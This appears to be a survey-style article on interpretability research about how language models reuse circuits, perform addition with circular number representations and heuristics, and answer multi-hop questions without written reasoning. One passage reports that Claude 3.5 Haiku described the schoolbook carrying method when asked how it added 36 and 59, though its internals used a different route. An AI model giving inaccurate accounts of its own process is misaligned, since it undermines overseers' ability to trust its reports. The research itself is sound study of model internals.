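Here drop(*A*, *B*) is the accuracy the model loses on task *A* when the researchers ablate the circuit for task *B*. Suppose a model loses 60 percentage points on addition when they ablate the addition circuit, and an average of 55 when they ablate one of the other five circuits instead. The gap is then only 5 points, even though addition depends heavily on the addition circuit.

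Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so they also ablated an equal number of random parts from outside each circuit, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Necessity is the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost by ablating this control, divided by the intact model's accuracy.

| Parts | Search method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) |
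|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were consistent across prompts but not specific to their tasks. On average, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. The pattern held when the researchers set activity to its average instead of zero.

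The averages do not hold for every model and task. The 5.4-point gap for RelP components comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI had no effect on IOI accuracy, and ablating the circuits for logical expressions had little effect at either level.

High reuse doesn't require the model to be good at the task. Li and Subramani also traced component circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B and found that reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, when the model's accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was still near chance.

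### Why component circuits look alike

Most of the overlap between component circuits comes from MLP blocks. They make up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of its circuits. In the two Gemma models, they make up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so it is more likely than a single attention head to include something relevant to a given prompt.

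The EAP-IG circuit for a prompt in Gemma 2 2B contains on average 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task, so high overlap between circuits is almost unavoidable. Two random sets of 22 blocks would have an overlap of about 0.73. In the Gemma models, the search returned identical circuits for IOI and logical expressions.

This also weakens two of the measurements. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for a matched control. Ablating the circuit might also make accuracy collapse on every task, in which case the specificity gap can't show which task the circuit matters to most.

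A more selective test avoids part of this problem. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separately ablated the components common to both circuits and those found in only one. They counted a component only if it appeared on every prompt of a task. The common components mattered most to every task except addition. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the components found only in its circuit damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

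For addition, by contrast, ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. The smallest circuits, with 1% of components, were also specific to addition in most models. So component circuits can be specific to a task, although a larger circuit may hide this by including parts that every task needs.

It's less clear that these components do the adding. Addition was the only one of the six tasks with a numerical answer, so they might instead read or write numbers. A second task with numbers but no addition would help to separate these possibilities.

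Fourteen MLP blocks and three attention heads appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. One head sends most of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, a common sign that a head is inactive. Another attends mainly to the body of the prompt, especially to the digits in addition and the names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and it attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions more than most heads do. The three heads seem to have general-purpose roles, but Li and Subramani didn't test what information the second and third heads pass on, and they left the MLP blocks for later work.

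### Whether smaller parts solve the problem

One reply is that components are too coarse a unit to compare. Two tasks can use the same MLP block but different neurons inside it, so comparing neurons should show whether the tasks share a computation.

The specificity gaps for neurons support this, but reuse is low, and a circuit that covers 4% of what matters on a typical prompt is a poor description of how the model performs the task.

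Features have a similar problem. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits had an average specificity gap of 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The main advantage of features was that their circuits had about a tenth as many parts.

On IOI, the parts that recur across prompts may not be the ones that produce the answer. Ablating the 256 features that appeared on at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top 10% of features for each prompt instead reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. However, the second ablation probably removed several times as many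 features, which may explain part of the difference.

Low reuse among neurons also doesn't show that the model uses a different procedure for each prompt. Suppose one group of neurons represents "Mary" and another represents "John", and the same attention head copies whichever name it receives. Different neurons would be active on each prompt because the names differ, but the procedure would be the same.

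Neurons can be shared by closely related tasks and still be specific to those tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks across four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, much larger than those in Li and Subramani's study. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

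They then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with activity from prompts that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, but only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The difference was largest for formal reasoning, where accuracy fell by 32.0 points within the domain and 3.0 points outside it. It was smallest for social reasoning, with falls of 7.9 and 2.0 points.

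These results are much better evidence of shared computation than high overlap alone, because they come with a baseline of unrelated tasks and tests of what the neurons do. But tasks in the same domain have similar vocabulary, so some of the shared neurons may represent the subject rather than the reasoning. Han and colleagues found that overlap still carried information about the domain after they controlled for similarity in meaning. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else.

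When the shared parts are features, their specificity also varies among tasks. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) groups features that tend to be active together and ablates the groups. Ablating the groups for facts about countries left most other tasks at or near 100% accuracy, but ablating those for changing the form of a verb reduced accuracy on every task, in some cases to between 62% and 73%.

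### Different search methods find different circuits

EAP-IG and RelP both produce consistent component circuits and specific neuron circuits, but they differ in which parts they include. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

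Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies a change in a part's output by a gradient. But it calculates the gradient only once, treating the attention weights as fixed and each neuron's activation function as linear. *RelP* (2025) reports that, on IOI prompts, the method approximates the scores from real patching better than plain attribution patching does, particularly for MLP outputs. In Li and Subramani's experiments, RelP selected fewer components from early layers.

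Comparing circuits from different papers is risky because two methods can find different circuits for the same task. If one paper uses EAP-IG on addition and another uses RelP on IOI, an overlap of 0.2 is about what the two methods would give for a single task, so it isn't evidence that the model uses different procedures for the two tasks. A high overlap is also hard to interpret if the method tends to select the same MLP blocks for every task. Researchers who want to compare tasks need to use one method throughout, with an unrelated task as a baseline.

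The disagreement also doesn't show that either method is wrong, because a model can have several working circuits for one task. The two nearly separate IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small both passed a test of necessity, since ablating either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance when choosing between two names. The finding that different-looking circuits can share a mechanism also extends beyond copying tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeated its main comparisons on subject-verb agreement and again found circuits with different edges that transferred broadly between rare and common words. It recommends running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

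### General operations and better tests

Another reply is that unrelated tasks do share components, but that this is not a problem. A model that can find relevant words, keep track of what belongs to what and copy an answer could use these operations on many tasks, including new ones. Li and Subramani suggest that this reuse may help models generalise. If so, the components shared by every task are worth studying for their own sake.

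Shared parts may well be specific to the tasks that share them, but overlap alone can't establish this. An MLP block that appears in every circuit might perform one general operation, or it might contain separate neurons for each task. Even if the operation is general, it doesn't explain what two particular tasks have in common that other tasks lack.

A study of one error shows how general and specialised parts can work together. In the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the earlier answer makes "Tokyo" more likely, so it competes with "Beijing". Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B, using 19 relation types in four families. They ablated 80 heads and measured recovery, the share of the model's lost preference for the right answer that returned.

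Heads found on a mixture of relations had an average recovery of 1.46, compared with 1.40 for heads found on the tested relation itself. A value above 1 means the model preferred the right answer more strongly than it did before the distracting sentence was added. Heads that rarely appeared in the searches had a recovery of 0.08. Recovery still depended on the relation. Compared with the average set of heads tested on the same relation, it was 0.51 higher for heads found on that relation, 0.07 higher for heads found on other relations in the same family, and 0.05 lower for heads found on relations in another family. The model therefore seems to have a shared group of heads for this error, with some variation between relations. However, all the prompts have the same form and provoke the same error, so this is closer to sharing across versions of one task than across unrelated tasks.

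Testing whether one task's circuit works on another task can distinguish a shared procedure from parts that every task needs. Those general parts may be necessary for both tasks, but they usually can't perform either one alone. In GPT-2 Small, for example, Hanna and colleagues found a component overlap of at least 0.25 between every pair of circuits. But except for a few related tasks, most circuits had near-zero faithfulness on each other's tasks.

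Transfer can also reveal relationships that are not clear from overlap. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for five tasks about linguistic form, such as subject-verb agreement, with circuits for five tasks that require reasoning or knowledge. They used five models with two to eight billion parameters. The median edge overlap was 0.15 between two tasks about form and 0.11 between a task about form and one about reasoning or knowledge, too small a difference to separate the groups clearly. But circuits for tasks about form were more faithful on each other's tasks than on tasks from the other group.

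Hanna and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Small also show that a moderate overlap between two circuits can be misleading about whether each works on the other's task. The circuits for naming a word's category and for naming the country of a capital had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two versions of a task about plausible numbers had a similar overlap, 0.64, but transferred well in both directions.

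The 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects is therefore weak evidence by itself that the two tasks use a common procedure. This is true even though Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks can't have inflated the figure. Their repair experiment is still good evidence because it tested how one group of heads affects another. The feature swaps between languages are also still good evidence, since they changed the answer as predicted.

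These experiments most undermine the claim that researchers can remove one ability by switching off its component circuit, because doing so usually damaged unrelated abilities about as much as the targeted one. Methods that edit a whole weight matrix to change one fact could have the same problem. Changing particular neurons, or a direction in the model's activity, may be more precise, but researchers would still need to test the edited model on tasks they didn't intend to affect.

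## Addition reused outside arithmetic questions

A model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 to 8, by using a separate procedure for months, or by recalling a memorised answer for that month and interval. Addition is the most fully described case of one mechanism serving different kinds of question, because researchers have traced it to individual neurons in several models. Most of the evidence concerns neurons, features and signals, so it avoids the main weakness of comparing whole components, which is that they tend to appear in every circuit.

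### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found evidence that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent numbers using a line combined with several circles. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and analyzed how its activity changed from number to number with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into repeating waves. The clearest waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also included a wave that repeats every 100 numbers, because it was large and fits a decimal number system.

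The number *n* is at an angle of 360*n*/*T* degrees on a circle with period *T*, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. Numbers that are *T* apart are at the same point. A number's position on the circle with period 10 therefore gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 shows whether it is odd or even.

To test whether GPT-J uses these positions, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched its activity for one number into a sum that contained a different number. In the best layer, the real activity raised the logit of the new answer by 8.34. A reconstruction from just the line and four circles raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. On integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the reconstruction did worse than a general-purpose compression of the same size, so those operations may need information that the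 circles leave out.

Circles suit addition because the angle of a sum is the sum of the angles. If *a* and *b* are the angles of two numbers, the coordinates of their sum are:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

Researchers call this procedure the Clock algorithm, because it amounts to turning a clock hand from one number's position by the other number's angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J carries it out in four steps:

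1. The model places each number on the circles at that number's own token.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both positions to the last token.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the position of the sum.
4. Later MLP blocks convert that position into a logit for the answer.

The third step is the least certain. The MLP blocks read the positions of the two numbers and write the position of their sum, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplications that the formulas require. The position of the sum also accounted for less of the answer in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

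### August plus six months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours. Several of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They found that the model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and converts 14 into February in later layers. It does the addition on each circle separately:

| Period | Angle of 8 | Angle of 6 | Angle of the sum | What this implies about the sum |
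|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | It leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | It ends in 4 |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | It could be 14, but not 4 or 24 |

On the circle with period 10, the angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°. The cosine addition formula gives the same result: 0.309 × (−0.809) − (−0.951) × (−0.588) = −0.809, which is the cosine of 144°.

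The circle with period 100 could distinguish all these sums by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, while they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues ablated only the two neurons that track odd and even sums, some of the model's probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours.

Llama does not seem to add directly on a circle of twelve months, although it does arrange the months in a circle at the token that names the month. At the last token, the answer begins to appear in layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for it there until layers 22 to 25. The model's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't calculate on a circle, where passing December would be no harder than any other step. For intervals of up to two years, Llama was right on every question where the sum was 12 or less, but on only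 55% of the rest.

The weekday circle may not be continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama's early activity around the circle in equal steps. The model's behaviour changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, as though the circle were seven separate states. Ordinary text didn't produce activity in the gaps. A circular arrangement can therefore reflect how concepts are related even if the model doesn't use the circle to compute.

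### Swapping sums and months

To find where Llama does the addition, Feucht and colleagues trained small sets of directions, each carrying the starting month, the interval or the answer. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, swapping the month or interval directions between two prompts changed the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. After that block, swaps of the starting month succeeded far less often, while swaps of the answer succeeded 85% of the time. The same change occurred at the same block for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

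The researchers then swapped the answer directions between tasks. Patching from "6+8=" into any question about months should produce February. Patching from sums into the three calendar and clock tasks gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy.

The reverse experiment patched from questions about months into plain sums. More than 60% of the time, the model gave the hidden sum from the month question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It gave different numbers for questions whose sums were 3 and 15, even though the answer to both is March. The patch never made the model more likely to name a month, so the model seems to be working with ordinary numbers at the point where the patch was taken.

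These swaps also helped locate the model's mistakes. When Llama gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", patching into a sum still revealed the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. Many of the errors therefore come after the addition, when the model converts a large number into a month.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP block, that write strongly to the answer directions for plain sums. These include all but one of the neurons that passed the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours. The table gives accuracy for intervals of up to one full cycle.

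| Task | Intact model | The 28 neurons ablated | All other neurons in the block ablated | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this block's contribution to the answer, although the model can still answer some questions without them. Ablating them also cut accuracy from 95% to 50% on reworded questions such as "Today is Friday. In three days, what day will it be?" All these questions require addition, so ablating the same neurons on questions about capitals would show whether they are specific to addition.

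The neurons fall into groups that match the circles. The period-5 group, for example, responds to every fifth sum and writes to the period-5 circle. Each neuron pushes in a fixed direction on its circle, and the combined push points to roughly the right position.

The neurons may also supply the multiplications that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each MLP neuron in Llama computes two values from the residual stream, applies a simple function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons computed one value mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the interval. On plain sums, though, both values depended on both numbers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

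The same neurons matter to all four tasks and respond in similar patterns, and the signals they help to write can be swapped between tasks. It is still unclear how much of that signal the circles explain.

### How much the circles explain

To test the circles themselves, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to find them, then used the probes to change the sum in other tasks. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the model's answers moved to the expected month, weekday or hour.

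But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size to get this effect. The results also varied by prompt. Steering worked for most target months with "seven months after January" but mostly failed with "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the research, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The swaps between tasks used activity at its natural size, so they avoid the scaling problem. They are good evidence that the tasks share a signal, but they don't show that the signal consists only of circles.

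Weekdays fit the account least well. To predict the results of the swaps, the researchers had to assume that the model counts Monday as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They have no good explanation for either numbering. Choosing the numbering after seeing the results also makes a match easier to find, so for weekdays the ablations are better evidence than the swaps.

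The circles matter less in at least one newer model. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, trained 22 directions that control the answers to sums in Gemma4-12B. The 11 directions most aligned with the circles recovered 23% of the full set's effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma uses a separate token for each digit, whereas Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, which may explain part of the difference.

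Gemma shares much of its number signal between tasks. Directions trained on addition or subtraction recovered an average of 77% of the effect on the other operation. Directions transferred between sums in text and the same kind of sums in images recovered only 53%, but rotating and rescaling them to match raised this to 91%. The model seems to arrange numbers in nearly the same way for text and images, but along partly different directions.

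Studies of models trained from scratch also suggest that the circles are one of several solutions. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that whether the circles appear depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens and, when each number is a single token, on the training method. In a small transformer that did learn the circles, *Assign and Add* (2026) found one addition circuit that handled both plain numbers and variables standing for numbers.

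### Sums that the text doesn't state

Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses addition in text that contains no arithmetic question. Lindsey and colleagues began with an attribution graph for 36 + 59, which has two main paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other contains a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

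The researchers then looked for other texts where the 6-and-9 feature was active. They found several in which adding the two digits helps to predict the next number:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One started at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45.
- In a table of monthly costs, each entry was about $8,970 higher than the last. After $26,880, the next cost began with 35.
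- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the next item was the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

The graph for the citation contains five features that the researchers recognised from plain addition problems, along with features for when the journal was founded. Suppressing the feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 changed the predicted year, mostly by affecting later features for the sum. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

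This replacement is good evidence that the citation uses the same step as a written sum. For the astronomical table and the costs, the only evidence is that the feature was active at the right place. Lindsey and colleagues also don't explain what leads the model to add, or how it selects the numbers.

The result of an addition can also be used in another calculation. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also activate features that lead to 27. Other features, which respond to the further step in the expression, favour the path to 27. The evidence for this part of the account comes from the graph alone.

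Claude and Llama both handle the last digit separately from the approximate size of the sum, but they may use different methods. Claude's features for specific pairs of digits resemble entries in a memorised addition table, while the Clock algorithm in Llama uses one rule for every pair. However, transcoders tend to split a concept into many narrow features, so they could make a single rule look like a table.

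### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models don't use a single rule for arithmetic. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. In Llama-3-8B, a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Within the later MLP blocks, the model needed only about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) to answer correctly.

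They plotted how each of these neurons responded to different pairs of numbers and matched 91% of them to at least one simple rule, which they call a heuristic. Some neurons respond when the result is in a certain range, others when a number is even or has a particular pattern of digits. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly favours the right answer, 158, along with many wrong ones. Other neurons favour different sets of numbers that also include 158, so together the neurons make 158 the most likely answer.

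Two ablation experiments support this. In the first, ablating all the neurons for one heuristic cut accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems it covers, and by less on other problems. The second used the numbers in each problem and its answer to predict which neurons should matter. Ablating those neurons reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics.

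Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as one part of this "bag of heuristics". Both accounts can correctly describe the same neuron. For example, a neuron that responds to even results follows a simple rule and also has a period of 2. The accounts differ on how the neurons work together. The model has a collection of heuristics if each neuron independently favours certain answers, but something closer to the Clock algorithm if neurons with the same period jointly compute a position that later layers use.

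The groups of neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B are evidence of such joint computation. But the model could use both methods at different stages. In GPT-J, earlier MLP blocks compute the position of the sum and later ones convert it into an answer. Heuristics that favour a range of answers might perform this conversion.

### Whether a changing set of heuristics is one circuit

Two sums can use the same components but different neurons. Requiring the same neurons seems too strict a test of whether they share a mechanism, since an addition table is a single mechanism even though each sum uses a different entry.

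A more useful requirement is that one general rule lets researchers predict which neurons will take part in a new problem. The heuristics partly meet this requirement, because Nikankin and colleagues could choose the important neurons from the numbers in the problem. Extending this to all of arithmetic is harder, because about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. The researchers therefore treat the four operations as separate circuits at the level of neurons.

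The neurons should also keep the same roles from one problem to another. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this in Llama-3-8B on neurons that mattered in all three problem formats (symbols, computer code and words). The types of heuristic matched to a neuron had an average overlap of 0.75 between any two formats. Only 31% of the neurons had exactly the same types in all three, although the figure for addition was 54%. The roles are fairly stable but not fixed, as we would expect if the formats share much of one mechanism.

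Whether the mechanism works on new numbers matters more than how to count the circuits. The Clock algorithm works for any two positions on the circles, whereas a set of heuristics works only where enough neurons promote the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama failed did not lack relevant neurons, but the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker than on problems it solved.

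### Similar circles, different circuits

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, asked whether tasks can use each other's computations when their circuits have few neurons in common. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on nine cyclic tasks, using sequences such as months, weekdays, musical notes and the letters of the alphabet. In each question, the model had to move one or two steps forwards or backwards. The model met the accuracy requirements on seven of the nine tasks, and all seven had a circular arrangement that also appeared with new prompt templates.

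For each task, the researchers searched one layer for the smallest set of MLP neurons that preserved at least 80% of the layer's contribution to the right answer. The seven sets had a median overlap of only 0.12, and only three of them stayed above 80% on new templates.

They then tested transfer between pairs of tasks. For example, they switched off the neurons of the months circuit while the model answered a question about weekdays, then set those neurons to their values from a months question at a similar point in the cycle. They measured performance as the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, and calculated the share of the lost performance that the second step restored.

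Activity from the months question should repair the answer to the weekdays question if both require the same step, such as moving two forward, but not if the steps differ.

Across 42 pairings of tasks, activity from the same step restored 0.65 more than activity from a different step (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.84). A finer measure of how similarly two circuits move positions around the circle barely correlated (0.03) with the strength of the repair. Desai and Pendharkar conclude that a circular arrangement isn't enough for two tasks to use each other's computations, because the operations also have to match. They leave open whether mismatched operations cause any of the mistakes models normally make.

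The matching activity had a much smaller advantage over the other two controls, which used activity from the opposite side of the cycle or a random set of neurons. It restored only 0.25 more than the average of all three controls. If both averages cover the same comparisons, the matching activity beat the other two controls by only about 0.05 on average. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the wrong step does harm than that the right step supplies a computation the model was missing.

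The repairs may also indicate more sharing than the overlap of 0.12 suggests. The researchers switched off the months neurons during the weekdays question, and there would have been nothing to repair unless that question already depended on them. A search for the smallest sufficient set can easily leave out neurons that a task normally uses, and it can pick different neurons for two tasks that draw on the same larger group.

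This could partly reconcile the results with the 28 shared neurons in Llama, but the questions also differed. Feucht and colleagues asked about intervals of up to two full cycles, while Desai and Pendharkar asked for at most two steps and listed the whole cycle in the prompt. Qwen could have found the answer by moving along that list without adding. Asking it for longer intervals without the list, then swapping activity between those questions and plain sums, would test whether it has a shared addition mechanism like Llama's.

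## Two-step questions answered without writing out the steps

When Llama-3.1-8B answers a question about months, it adds two numbers and then converts the sum into a month, so the result of one step becomes the input of the next. If models can do this in general, a modest number of circuits for simple questions could be combined to answer a much larger number of harder ones. Researchers have mostly studied this with two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to answer immediately, so any chaining must happen inside it.

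### Three ways to reach the answer

Sequential composition means applying one function to the result of another. Let *f* map a city to its state, and let *g* map a state to its capital. The capital of the state containing a city *x* is then *g*(*f*(*x*)). For example, *f*(Dallas) = Texas and *g*(Texas) = Austin. The middle value, Texas, is the bridge entity.

A model could also answer "Austin" without composing the two steps. It might have memorised the answer to the whole question because the same sentence appeared in its training data. Or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which often appear in the same texts. A direct association can be quite general. For example, a model could learn one rule that maps any large American city to the nearest state capital, without representing the state.

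A researcher can test these possibilities by changing the middle value. If the model composes the two steps, replacing Texas with California inside the model should make it answer "Sacramento". If it memorised the answer or uses a direct association, the answer would stay the same, because neither method depends on the state.

### The compositionality gap

The usual behavioural measure is the compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022 with the GPT-3 models. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts:

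gap = 1 − (both facts and the two-hop question right) / (both facts right)

Suppose a model knows both facts needed for 60 of 100 two-hop questions and answers 36 of those 60 correctly. The gap is 1 − 36/60, or 40%. The other 40 don't count, because the model may have failed them simply by not knowing a fact.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap on 18 tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author or the Spanish for a word's opposite. Each prompt had ten solved examples. The three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a gap of 20% to 100%, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. However, it did not shrink between the 70-billion and 405-billion models.

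Some of this gap may arise because the models didn't recognise the task, which the examples never named. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter model came much closer to closing it. Writing out the reasoning also helped. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model from the same generation that reasons before it answers.

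### Ruling out shortcuts

A right answer to a two-hop question is weak evidence of composition if the model could have found it another way. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks asks where the company that makes a product has its headquarters. For the Toyota Alphard, the company is Toyota and the city is also called Toyota, so the model only has to copy a word from the question. (They left out examples like this when they studied the model's internal activity.)

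Other shortcuts are harder to spot. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give an example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*: which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? The answer is the United States, which is a good guess for any question about hosting the Olympics, and which a model has probably seen alongside her name many times. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together during training.

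In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) avoided such associations by linking unrelated facts through numbers. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, but texts about Tesla are unlikely to mention it. Each type of question also had many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would be correct less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which a model may treat as just another name for Andrew Johnson, reducing a two-hop question to a single step.

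The strictest test is to train a model on invented facts, because it can't have seen them combined. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. Models may therefore handle facts learned late in training differently from those learned earlier, so these failures don't show that they can't combine familiar facts.

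### How well current models do

GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Newer models did much better, especially when the prompt ended with filler (the numbers from 1 to 300).

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

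Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the failures, because Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on this test, answered 99.7% of the single facts correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. The Gemini results are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt marked a response wrong if it returned any reasoning, and estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the scores.

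Open models show a similar decline with each hop. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removed any chain with a direct link between entities that weren't neighbours in the chain. They then tested each model only on chains whose individual facts it knew. With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37–64% of the two-hop questions correctly, a compositionality gap of 36–63%. None scored above 12% on questions with four or more hops.

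The same models answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt stated the facts, even though it used invented names and included 16 irrelevant chains. They scored at least 94% on three-hop questions, but the best score on six-hop questions was 29%. These models therefore follow short chains much more easily when they don't have to recall the facts.

Smaller models can fail even then. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained from scratch on prompts of seven short sentences. Three each gave one person's birth year, three each said that two people were born in the same year, and the last asked for a birth year that required combining two of these statements. No model reliably beat random guessing, which is right a third of the time, even with eight billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The largest transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained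 no other text, but a model could do equally well by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two.

In 2024, Biran and colleagues proposed that models often identify the bridge entity too late. A transformer passes through its layers once for each token. If it works out "Texas" only in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that could supply the capital of Texas. Biran and colleagues corrected some wrong answers by copying activity from a later layer back into an earlier one, a method they called back-patching. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models often retrieve the bridge entity but don't use it in higher layers.

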